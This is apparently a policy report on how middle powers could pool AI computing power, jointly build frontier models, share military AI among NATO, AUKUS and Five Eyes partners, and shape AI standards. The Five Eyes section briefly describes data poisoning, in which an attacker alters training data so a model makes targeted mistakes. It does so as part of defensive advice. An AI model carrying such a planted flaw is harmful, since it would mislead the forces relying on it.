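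The leaders also expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion, including "arbitrary export restrictions". Two days later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States only four days earlier. American companies are exempt if they report what they ship, so a Southeast Asian customer may find it easier to rent computing power from an American company than to buy chips. The Accelerator's Asian and Australian backers will have to decide whether they meant to fund that kind of access.

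## Pooling computing power and building models together

Governments that do not want to rent computing power on terms the US government can change may buy or build it together. The designs mostly copy earlier joint projects in science, satellites and aircraft. Depending on the design, members get computing time, shares in a company, or access to a finished model.

| Design | What members pay | What they get | Who decides |
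|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supercomputers (EuroHPC) | Part of the cost of each machine | Computing time for researchers and companies that apply | The EU and participating states |
| Joint purchase (EU gigafactories) | Advance orders for computing time | A guaranteed share of the time | Private owners, within the contract |
| Research body (CERN) | Annual dues based on national income | Shared equipment and published results | A council with one vote per state |
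| Shareholder company (Intelsat, Airbus) | Capital | Ownership, services and industrial work | Shareholders |
| US-led allied project | Money, chips, energy and talent | Access to models, probably in tiers | The US government, after consulting allies |

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, already pools computing power. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports 12 supercomputers across Europe and 19 "AI factories", which help start-ups and small companies use them. This works well for thousands of modest projects, but training a frontier model would tie up one of these supercomputers for years and shut out everyone else.

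CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because accelerators became too expensive for any one European country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that AI is similarly expensive but has far more military uses. CERN publishes its results and has worked with scientists from rival states, which a coalition could hardly do with a model that finds weaknesses in other countries' software.

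A company can keep secrets and sell a product. Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, tied members' shares and votes to their use of the system. The American member started with 61 per cent, and a later agreement capped each member's vote at 40 per cent. Airbus had a balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from its first customers. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud services that had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for a product. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

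### An allied project led by the United States

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. He models it most closely on the F-35 fighter programme, in which an American company builds the aircraft with allied subcontractors. Allies joined in three tiers according to what they paid, and their tier determines how much technology they receive and how early they get aircraft. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

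The AI project would grow in five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance, because companies will already have bought the current one.
2. The project builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, with safety tests before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster every one or two years.
4. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project, which draws in private and national developers.
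5. The project shares information about its training runs with adversaries such as China, which remain outside it, and may let them inspect its sites.

Belfield compares this project with one run by a company and one run by a single government. The table shows how he ranks the three on seven qualities.

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | US and allies | One government | Company |
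| Secure against theft | One government | US and allies | Company |
| Safe | US and allies | One government | Company |
| Non-adversarial | US and allies | Company | One government |
| Peaceful | US and allies | Company | One government |
| Hard to misuse | US and allies | Company | One government |
| Feasible | Company | One government | US and allies |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven qualities, mainly because several governments would know about every training run, so one leader could not secretly use the model for a surprise attack or against opponents at home. But "non-adversarial" and "peaceful" both depend largely on how much rivals fear the project, so scoring them separately comes close to counting one advantage twice. The project also ranks last on feasibility, which all its other advantages depend on.

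The US government needs allied money less than it did when Belfield wrote in 2024. He thought then that a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars might force even the largest company to bet its future on it. Brookings reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. The US government can also get Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips through ordinary trade. Reassuring rivals remains a good reason to include allies, but Belfield concedes that China might feel threatened by a project that keeps the best chips for its members. He also concedes that the fourth phase would concentrate power by reducing perhaps four frontier projects to one.

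### Plans that leave Washington out

Belfield considered an allied project without the United States a distant second best, useful mainly as a threat. After the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, others took the idea more seriously.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) sets out what it would take for middle powers to build a frontier model themselves. The founders would be the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American protection or could get a better deal alone. A company with a small, powerful leadership would build the model, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company. As with Airbus, the public would take the early risk and own the result. He expects a frontier model about two years after launch if all goes well.

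| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other political costs | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and repurposed computing power | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht calls these figures informed guesses, and some are imprecise. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $8 million a year each they would cost $4.8 billion. The total is still the right order of magnitude, because chips and data centres make up more than half of it.

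Leicht rejects cheaper versions. He argues that a company that stays a few months behind the frontier is of little use, because middle powers can buy the best American models as long as the United States keeps selling them. If it stops, he says, the company can no longer study those models and will fall further behind. He does not expect governments to pay for the full version, writing that "in the real world, none of this will happen."

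*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues for spending on putting AI to use instead. Guest authors wrote it for RUSI, the British defence think tank, before Leicht's essay appeared. They argue that for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, a model close to the frontier is good enough if people integrate it well into their work. They propose a British–Canadian partnership with a joint fund for defence applications, shared purchasing and testing, military trials and staff exchanges. Other allies in Europe and Asia could join later.

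The dispute depends on how much the last few months of progress are worth, which varies by task. A hospital can schedule operations with last year's model, but a cyberdefence team may lose to an attacker who has this year's. Leicht's argument also leaves out a case between open sales and a permanent ban, in which access stops for some weeks and then returns. A second-best model that a country can run itself would keep essential services going during the interruption.

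Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", which would fit that middle case. Members would share large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would focus on AI for robots, power grids, hospitals and other systems where buyers care more about who controls the software than about its price. China is already strong in this area and installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the plan relies on customers who would refuse Chinese systems on security grounds.

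Those customers would mostly be governments. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1 per cent of that to joint AI products would create €20 billion of annual demand. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour one another's suppliers, with exceptions for security. Brookings estimates that its plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years and admits that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

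### What governments and companies have started

The EU's gigafactories are the largest of the projects under way. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited companies to build up to seven. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000. The EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion, and they hope private investors will add at least €20 billion. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states are part of the joint purchasing agreement.

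Private consortia have to finance the EU's AI gigafactories, which the European Commission expects to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion each. Governments promise to buy computing time once the sites open. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's orders can equal at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match those orders. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027.

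The tender also lets the big American cloud companies become major early customers, and the services they run from a gigafactory need not meet the tender's sovereignty conditions. Their contracts would make the sites easier to finance, but European users could end up renting computing power from Amazon or Microsoft at a site meant to reduce their dependence on such companies.

Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that none had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline proves little, since bidders often wait until the end. A second extension, for one of the two lots, is more worrying. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*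 (2026) gives those bidders until 4 February 2027 because some member states still have to complete their budget procedures and commit money. Winners then have about 18 months to start operating, so sites in that lot are unlikely to open before late 2028.

Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance on 14 February 2026 at the Munich Security Conference. They agreed to cooperate on secure computing power, research and training, and to bring in other trusted partners. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions no budget, site or number of chips.

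Companies from the two countries have offered more specific sums. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* that the Canadian developer Cohere announced a partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April, and that Schwarz Group, a German retailer with a large stake in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in future financing. Leicht proposes hiring staff from such companies but not building on their existing structures, because none has come close to the frontier.

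Japan's Noetra has 44 investors and research partners, including Sony, Honda and SoftBank. It plans to train models for robots and factories on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. A general model is planned for around the 2028 financial year and a robotics model for around 2030. Noetra is a national project, but Brookings suggests that other governments could make it their first joint investment.

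Britain has so far done more to lead cooperation on AI security than on building AI. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She offered to share lessons from Britain's testing of models, but not computing power. In October Chatham House was still urging Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain's own £500 million Sovereign AI programme supports Cosine, a company training a coding model with advice from British banks and defence firms, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. All of these efforts are far smaller than a frontier developer needs.

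### What a frontier cluster costs

Suppose a coalition wants to train a model at the current frontier in 100 days. Leading developers rarely publish how much computing a model takes, so this estimate assumes a cluster of 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. In 100 days the cluster would complete about 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations, which is within the range Belfield forecast for the GPT-6 generation of models.

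Leicht's 2026 estimate of $275 billion to $300 billion covers 3 million such chips and data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts, or $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip and $46 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At that price per chip, the coalition's 500,000 chips would cost $46 billion to $50 billion. They would draw a little under one gigawatt. The price per gigawatt gives a similar total, but it comes from the same estimate, so it is not an independent check. Leicht includes a premium for inexperienced builders, so an American cloud company might pay less.

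| Funds | Amount | Clusters at $50 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Group's commitment to Cohere | $0.6 billion | 0.01 |
| Firm EU money for gigafactories, matched by states | €2 billion ($2.3 billion) | 0.05 |
| Whole gigafactory programme | €30 billion ($34 billion) | 0.7 |
| Leicht's project, average year | $125 billion | 2.5 |
| Five US companies, 2026 | More than $700 billion | 14 |

The dollar value of the EU programme comes from DW (2026). The five American companies would spend that amount in about 18 days, although some of their spending is not on AI.

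The EU's target may also be too high for its budget. Its seven sites would need at least 600,000 chips, which would cost $55 billion to $60 billion at Leicht's prices. The programme could cover the shortfall with cheaper chips or more private money, and BTW Media notes that the sites will grow in two stages. Otherwise the EU will get fewer chips than it has announced.

A cluster is also only part of the expense, because developers use far more computing power on experiments, failed runs and coding agents than on the final training run. This is why Leicht's project needs six times as many chips as this example.

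### Siting and custody

Spreading sites across countries satisfies more governments but slows training. One of the largest EU sites, with 100,000 chips, would take 500 days to finish the example training run, whereas all 600,000 chips working together could finish it in 83. Operators can link separate sites, but Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. Large developers have since become better at training across sites. A coalition would still need fast connections between its sites and one operator with the authority to reserve all of them at once.

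Belfield would put the cluster in the United States, where American security agencies could guard it. Leicht would divide it among countries that can build quickly and those that can supply a lot of electricity. The host country has final physical control, since its police can enter the building and its grid operator can switch off the power. Allies that join to escape American control would therefore gain little from a site in the United States.

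A similar problem arises with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. Belfield describes two arrangements. The project could keep the weights in one place and let members use the model over the internet, which is safer against theft but allows the host to cut members off. Or it could give copies to licensed organisations in each country, which protects access but gives spies more targets.

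He compares the second arrangement to shipping enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. The comparison understates the difficulty, because inspectors can notice a missing fuel rod, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original untouched. As a compromise, the members could keep a sealed copy in a second member state and open it only if the host stops service. They would have to agree in advance on who could declare that the host had done so.

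### Votes and security clearances

Belfield considers giving every state a veto, giving every state one vote, and weighting votes by contributions. He expects the United States to reject all three and make the decisions itself, with allies free to object or leave. Brookings prefers a supermajority for major decisions about money and computing time, and would leave technical decisions to professionals.

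Capping the largest member's vote, as Intelsat did, and requiring a supermajority would suit Leicht's coalition better than allocating votes by contribution or giving each member one vote. The EU would need the support of at least one partner, but Canada and Australia could not overrule it together. The EU accounts for more than four-fifths of the three founders' combined economic output, so it would control every decision if votes followed contributions. With one vote each, Canada and Australia could spend the EU's money over its objections.

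Members also have to trust one another's staff. Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, while stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. At those levels, staff may have to disclose their finances and private lives, get permission to travel, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Many government sites also bar people with close relatives in adversary countries.

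Such rules would make it much harder to recruit the technical staff Leicht wants. He proposes hiring about 3,000 people, mostly from American laboratories, where many researchers are from China or have family there. The project could reserve the strictest vetting for people with access to the weights or the security systems and let others work on smaller models. That would exclude fewer researchers, but those limited to smaller models could not do some of the most useful work.

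### Chips under American law

All of these projects would need American chips. Noetra has chosen Nvidia, and the Commission has letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, though BTW Media stresses that these are neither orders nor promises of delivery. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) also notes that Europe still depends on American chips. The US government could therefore stop a project by refusing export licences, even if no American company or official took part in it.

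Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond to a US block on chips by withholding EUV machines, materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. He expects Nvidia to lobby for the project because it wants more customers and cannot make chips without these supplies. Brookings warns that presenting allied supplies as a weapon would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

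The shield is also slow. Washington can stop chip shipments at once, whereas a ban on EUV machines would take far longer to hurt the United States. Losing Korean memory chips would hurt it much sooner, but Leicht himself doubts that South Korea would join. Without South Korea, the founders would probably run out of new chips before the United States felt much pressure.

Brookings suggests buying chips jointly, keeping reserves of them, supporting manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus, and using open-weight models as a fallback. None of this would replace Nvidia for frontier training. Reserves lose value quickly as new chips appear, so a coalition would usually do better to install the chips it buys, which would keep working if deliveries stopped.

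That protection could disappear if the chips needed regular approval from an outside party to keep running normally. Belfield's paper also proposes a component that slows or stops a chip without such approval, to discourage smuggling. If Washington controlled the approvals, it could shut down an ally's cluster after the ally had paid for it. A coalition should agree on who would control the approvals before it orders the chips.

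## Sharing military AI and intelligence: NATO, AUKUS and the Five Eyes

Armed forces worry about outside control of their software for the same reason that builders of shared data centres worry about outside control of their chips, but armed forces have less freedom to avoid it. Forces that fight together need interoperable systems, and the quickest way to get them is to buy the same product from the same company, which for military AI is often American.

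### One submarine, two allies

Suppose an Australian patrol aircraft drops sonobuoys, floating microphones used to detect submarines. AI software on the aircraft picks out a sound that is probably a submarine, and the crew asks a British frigate to take over the search.

The frigate's system first has to interpret the report correctly. If the aircraft gives bearings from magnetic north and the frigate treats them as bearings from true north, the error near Sydney is about 12 degrees. A submarine 30 nautical miles away would appear about six miles from its real position. Allies agreed on conventions for such measurements long ago, but they have fewer for AI questions such as what a confidence score of 0.8 means.

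The report also has to travel over a network that both countries trust with secrets. If their secret networks do not connect, someone has to copy the report across by hand, which delays it. A submarine moving at 10 knots could be anywhere in an area of 79 square nautical miles after half an hour, and 314 after an hour, so doubling the delay quadruples the area to search. NATO countries in Afghanistan worked on separate national networks for years before connecting them in 2010.

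The frigate's captain needs to know how far to trust the software. Suppose, hypothetically, that it catches 90 per cent of submarines and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other sounds, and that one contact in 1,000 is a submarine. Only about 8 per cent of its alerts will then be real. If warmer, shallower water doubles the rate of false alarms, that drops to about 4 per cent. Water temperature and depth change how sound travels, so a test off Scotland is a poor guide to performance in the Coral Sea. The two navies have to agree on test conditions and share the results.

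Allies' rules on the use of force can also differ. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Either phrase could mean that an officer approves every shot, or only the area and type of target. If one ally's software sent possible targets to a weapon without a human check, a commander from the other country might have to refuse to take part.

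Finally, Britain may need US permission to share its own software with Australia, because US arms-export rules can apply if the software contains American code. Navies also guard raw recordings, which reveal how sensitive their sensors are. The allies can avoid much of this difficulty by sharing only the finished contact, without the software or recording behind it, but then the frigate's crew cannot check the contact or use the recording to improve their own software.

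### NATO's principles and its purchase of Maven

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. It contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability comes closest to a rule on human control. In NATO's summary of the strategy, it means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. The principles do not specify which decisions a person must make, so each member decides that for itself.

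NATO (2024) released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the revision made generative AI a top priority. The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad adds that the strategy called for making members' AI systems more interoperable and working more closely with industry and universities. NATO also proposed a network of testing facilities across the alliance, which could supply the shared test results that the frigate's captain lacked.

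NATO's largest practical step was to buy the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. Maven combines information from satellites, drones and other sources, and helps staff identify threats, choose targets and plan operations. NATO bought it on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the allies agreed to buy it without a competition and that the procurement took only six months, one of the fastest in NATO's history. Nine NATO countries were reportedly using Maven already.

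NATO did not disclose the price of Maven, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) later gave a figure of €480 million, which may have been confused with a $480 million US Army contract for Maven.

Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, meaning that it met all the requirements of NATO's operational command and could run on classified networks, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) uses a narrower phrase in its title, and the difference matters because staff may still be learning to use the system well. They have had some practice, in a 2026 exercise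 that used Maven and included officers from all 32 members, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 concludes*. Janes quotes a vice-admiral, Morley, as saying of Maven that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". By July NATO was using it to track Russian troops, according to a report in The Times relayed by 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*.

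Two US Army officers led the eight-person team behind the rollout, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Such a small team could move quickly because it was equipping NATO's own headquarters. But national forces choose their own software, and they also need networks to carry the data. NATO (2026) published its first alliance-wide strategy for 5G, 6G and satellite communications only in November 2026.

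### The dispute over American software

European governments are now choosing different systems. The table draws mainly on *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a November 2026 Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, and on InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of it, *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). The Polish entry comes from Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026) and Udinmwen's *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (2026), which puts the contract at $300 million.

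| Country | Choice | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Maven, for every branch of the armed forces | Contract reported November 2026 |
| Britain | Partnership with Palantir | Three years from 2025 |
| Netherlands | Some Palantir software now, European suppliers later | Replacement within two years |
| Germany | Shortlist without Palantir | In use from 2027 |
| France | Arcadia, a national system with several suppliers | Version for use in the field by mid-2027 |

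Palantir's supporters point to the record of its Maven system, which Ukraine has used widely against Russia and the Pentagon used in its war with Iran in 2026. NATO's top commander, the US general Alexus Grynkewich, said he had found nothing else that combined such varied data so flexibly. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, accused European officials on 27 November of recklessness for turning away from American technology. Karp was defending his company's sales, but some European officials also concede that Europe has no equal to Maven yet.

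Their opponents point to Ukraine's satellite links. An army that loses its connection in battle gains little from learning later who was to blame. On 13 October 2026 the Ukrainian government accused Washington of slowing its access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service. Elon Musk said the US military set the limits, and President Trump denied responsibility. In November Ukraine reported further disruption along the whole front.

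Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026) reports Palantir's claim that neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven system. That assurance covers only a sudden shutdown. If Palantir withdrew, software on NATO's own servers could keep running, but it would gradually become less useful without the company's security fixes and new AI models. Washington could also withhold the satellite images and other intelligence that make Maven valuable, and European software would not replace those.

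A person familiar with Germany's plans told Reuters that the shortlisted systems could meet about 80 per cent of the country's needs within a year. Whether that is enough depends on which needs are left unmet. Germany can do without some planning tools, but a German brigade in Lithuania would be in serious trouble if it could not exchange targeting data with NATO headquarters. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, who heads the German army, has asked whether the different platforms will work together.

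NATO members' different systems can work together if governments insist on it when they buy. Linking 32 different systems in pairs would take 496 links, but with a common standard each system needs only one connection. NATO already uses more than one supplier. Systematic, a company of Danish origin, supplies its land command system under a 2024 contract, and the system began working in June 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability for land command and control*. The alliance could require every supplier, including Palantir, to exchange data in open formats and let customers take their data elsewhere. That would protect members better than a promise about kill switches, and Poland and France would not have to agree about Palantir first.

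### AUKUS beyond submarines

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first part will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second, Pillar II, covers other advanced technology, including AI, autonomous vehicles, undersea systems, cyber operations and electronic warfare.

| Trial | Design | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| England, April 2023 | Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries searched for targets as one swarm | Partners exchanged AI models and retrained them during flights |
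| South Australia, late 2023 | Robotic vehicles faced electronic attacks, lasers and interference with satellite navigation | Partners studied weaknesses |
| California, early 2024 | Drones used AI to find ground targets in a live exercise | Partners reported faster detection and response |
| Scotland, September 2026 | Excalibur, an experimental British underwater drone, launched an unarmed torpedo | Launch succeeded |
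| California, October 2026 | Crewed and autonomous systems worked together at sea | Companies demonstrated new software |

The governments' announcements about the first three trials don't include error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the shared AI performed. Still, exchanging models and retraining them in flight is a harder test of interoperability than passing already processed contacts between crews.

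Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, explains that the torpedo launch was meant to prove the connection between the drone and the weapon, a Mk 48 torpedo that the United States and Australia developed together. Common fittings of this kind would let one navy's drones carry another's weapons, and Shephard's *Five years on* says they will probably be a priority for Pillar II.

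The October trial off southern California, described in Singsit's *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026), raises the question of human control most directly. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports that one British company showed software that divides tasks among underwater drones and lets them cooperate with less direction from commanders when communications fail. Such failures will be frequent because radio barely penetrates seawater. A drone that has lost contact can keep searching, but an officer cannot tell it whether to fire. The three governments need to agree in advance on what a drone may do without contact.

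US export rules were the main legal obstacle to this work. Even close allies normally needed an American licence to receive controlled military technology, and another to pass it on. Congress authorised an exemption in December 2023, and it took effect on 1 September 2024, after the State Department found that Britain and Australia had comparable controls. Approved companies and agencies in the three countries can now exchange most controlled items without a licence. The Australian government expected the exemption to cover more than 70 per cent of the American exports to Australia that fall under the arms rules. But it excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies, and one listed component can still delay a whole project. Australia also tightened its rules on passing military technology to people from other countries, which may make it harder to bring in partners such as Japan.

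In June 2025 the Pentagon began a review of AUKUS led by Elbridge Colby, an official who had doubted whether the United States could spare submarines for Australia. For six months Australia and Britain had to plan without knowing whether the United States, the leading member, would stay. The review ended in December and the United States stayed, but the Pentagon did not publish the findings.

Very little jointly developed AI is publicly known to have entered service. The nearest case, which resembles the submarine example, is software for P-8 patrol aircraft. In December 2023 the AUKUS defence ministers said their P-8s would use common AI software to process data from one another's sonobuoys, but they have not publicly confirmed that all three forces now use it on ordinary patrols. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, says Pillar II has created useful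 arrangements for cooperation and experiments but will be judged by what it delivers.

Delivery is slow, apparently because prize money pays for demonstrations, while a navy gets equipment when its own government places a large order. In July 2026 the Australian defence department awarded A$6.2 million to three companies in an AUKUS innovation contest (Australian Defence Magazine, *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced*, 2026). The Australian government has also announced A$176 million for 40 Australian-made Bluebottle uncrewed boats (McHerron, *AUKUS Pillar II developments*, 2026). The partners would speed up delivery by promising to buy whatever passes a trial.

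Britain and the United States are also working as a pair. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that a British defence ministry taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office will develop interoperable systems to protect sea lanes, airspace and critical infrastructure. Australia will have to make sure it can use the systems.

### What the Five Eyes advise

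The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intercepted communications since the early Cold War. Their cybersecurity agencies also publish joint advice. In November 2023 they and agencies from other countries issued guidelines for developing AI securely, and in April 2024 the five followed with advice on deploying it. They told organisations to:

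- check where models and data come from, and test models before using them
- restrict who can reach a model's weights
- log what users and the system do, and watch for attempts to manipulate or steal the model
- install security fixes quickly and keep a safe version to return to

In May 2025 several of the agencies added advice on training data. An attacker who can alter the data can teach a model to make specific mistakes, such as ignoring one type of submarine. The agencies recommended digital signatures and records of the data's origin so that users can notice changes. When allies train on one another's recordings, a breach in one country could corrupt the models of all five.

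On 22 June 2026 the heads of the five agencies issued a joint warning about frontier models, saying that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) connects the warning with Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding flaws in software. The agencies wanted organisations to strengthen their defences before an attack and, as the headline of Berger's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (2026) indicates, to use AI in doing so. Such advice is easy to give and also helps countries outside the group, but it does not give defenders access to the best models. In June 2026 that access depended on the US government.

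### Can a technology dispute damage intelligence sharing?

Intelligence partners cannot check most of what they receive, because the sender hides its sources. The sender also has to trust the recipient. By convention, a country that receives a secret report must get the sender's consent before passing it on or using it in public. A sender that doubts the recipient will ask can send less, and the recipient may never find out.

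The dispute over Huawei is the clearest test of whether disagreements about technology disrupt intelligence sharing. From 2019 American officials warned that they might share less intelligence with countries that used the Chinese company's equipment in their 5G networks. Britain still allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020, but reversed the decision in July after new US export rules threatened the company's supply of chips. There is no public evidence that the United States reduced intelligence sharing with Britain in those six months.

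Other disputes have interrupted intelligence sharing. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. The United States then cut off much of the intelligence it had supplied, though New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to press it towards peace talks. That November, CNN reported that Britain was withholding information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal.

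No comparable break over AI is publicly known. The Five Eyes issued their warning in June, the same month Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, so at least their cybersecurity agencies were still working together. But governments rarely announce that they are sharing less, and a decline could stay secret for years.

In the reported Caribbean case, Britain could hold back individual reports because it knew what they might be used for. Sharing is most likely to cause trouble when an ally trains a targeting model on thousands of shared reports, because the sender cannot easily withdraw one of them or tell which strikes it influenced. Partners could reduce this problem by recording which shared reports go into each model and agreeing that the sender can demand a new version trained without them.

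## Setting common technical standards and tests

Allied navies need common tests before they can trust one another's software, and civilian regulators and buyers need them too. Such tests often start as technical standards, which are published descriptions of an agreed way to do something, such as logging what an AI system does or measuring how often it errs. When countries share standards, a company can design one product for all of them. A company whose method becomes the standard also gets a head start, so governments care who writes standards.

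### From proposal to vote

Many international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.

A standard begins as a proposal put to a ballot. In October 2024, for example, the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 called a twelve-week ballot on a proposed standard for describing machine-learning models (Resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). If a majority approves such a proposal and enough countries offer experts, a working group writes a draft. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, later drafts go to all member countries, which comment through national "mirror committees". The countries then vote on the finished text, usually about three years after the proposal.

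The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes AI standards. Companies can join it and propose texts, but only governments can vote.

| Text | Who votes | What it needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC draft standard | National standards bodies | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| ITU, routine technical text | Governments, if a dispute reaches a meeting | No more than one government opposed |
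| ITU, text affecting policy or regulation | Governments | 70 per cent of replies in favour of considering it, then no government at the meeting opposed |

ISO and the ITU approve standards under different rules because their members differ. ISO's members are national standards bodies, and one that loses a vote can ignore the result because the standard is voluntary. ITU standards are also voluntary, but governments approve them and often use them in regulation, so governments want a veto over any standard that affects policy. In SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, each participating country has one vote. If 30 countries vote, it takes eight to block a standard, so no single country has a veto.

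Laws and contracts can make a voluntary standard binding. A city can require suppliers to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In the EU, a company that follows an officially listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

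### How much influence China has

China puts more state effort into standards than the United States does. According to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, a government agency represents China in ISO and the IEC, and the Chinese industry ministry represents it in the ITU. ANSI, the American member of ISO, is a private organisation. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026), a report by Europe's standards expert in China, counts more than 100 Chinese experts registered in SC 42 and 344 AI standards in China's domestic plan, 64 more than six months earlier.

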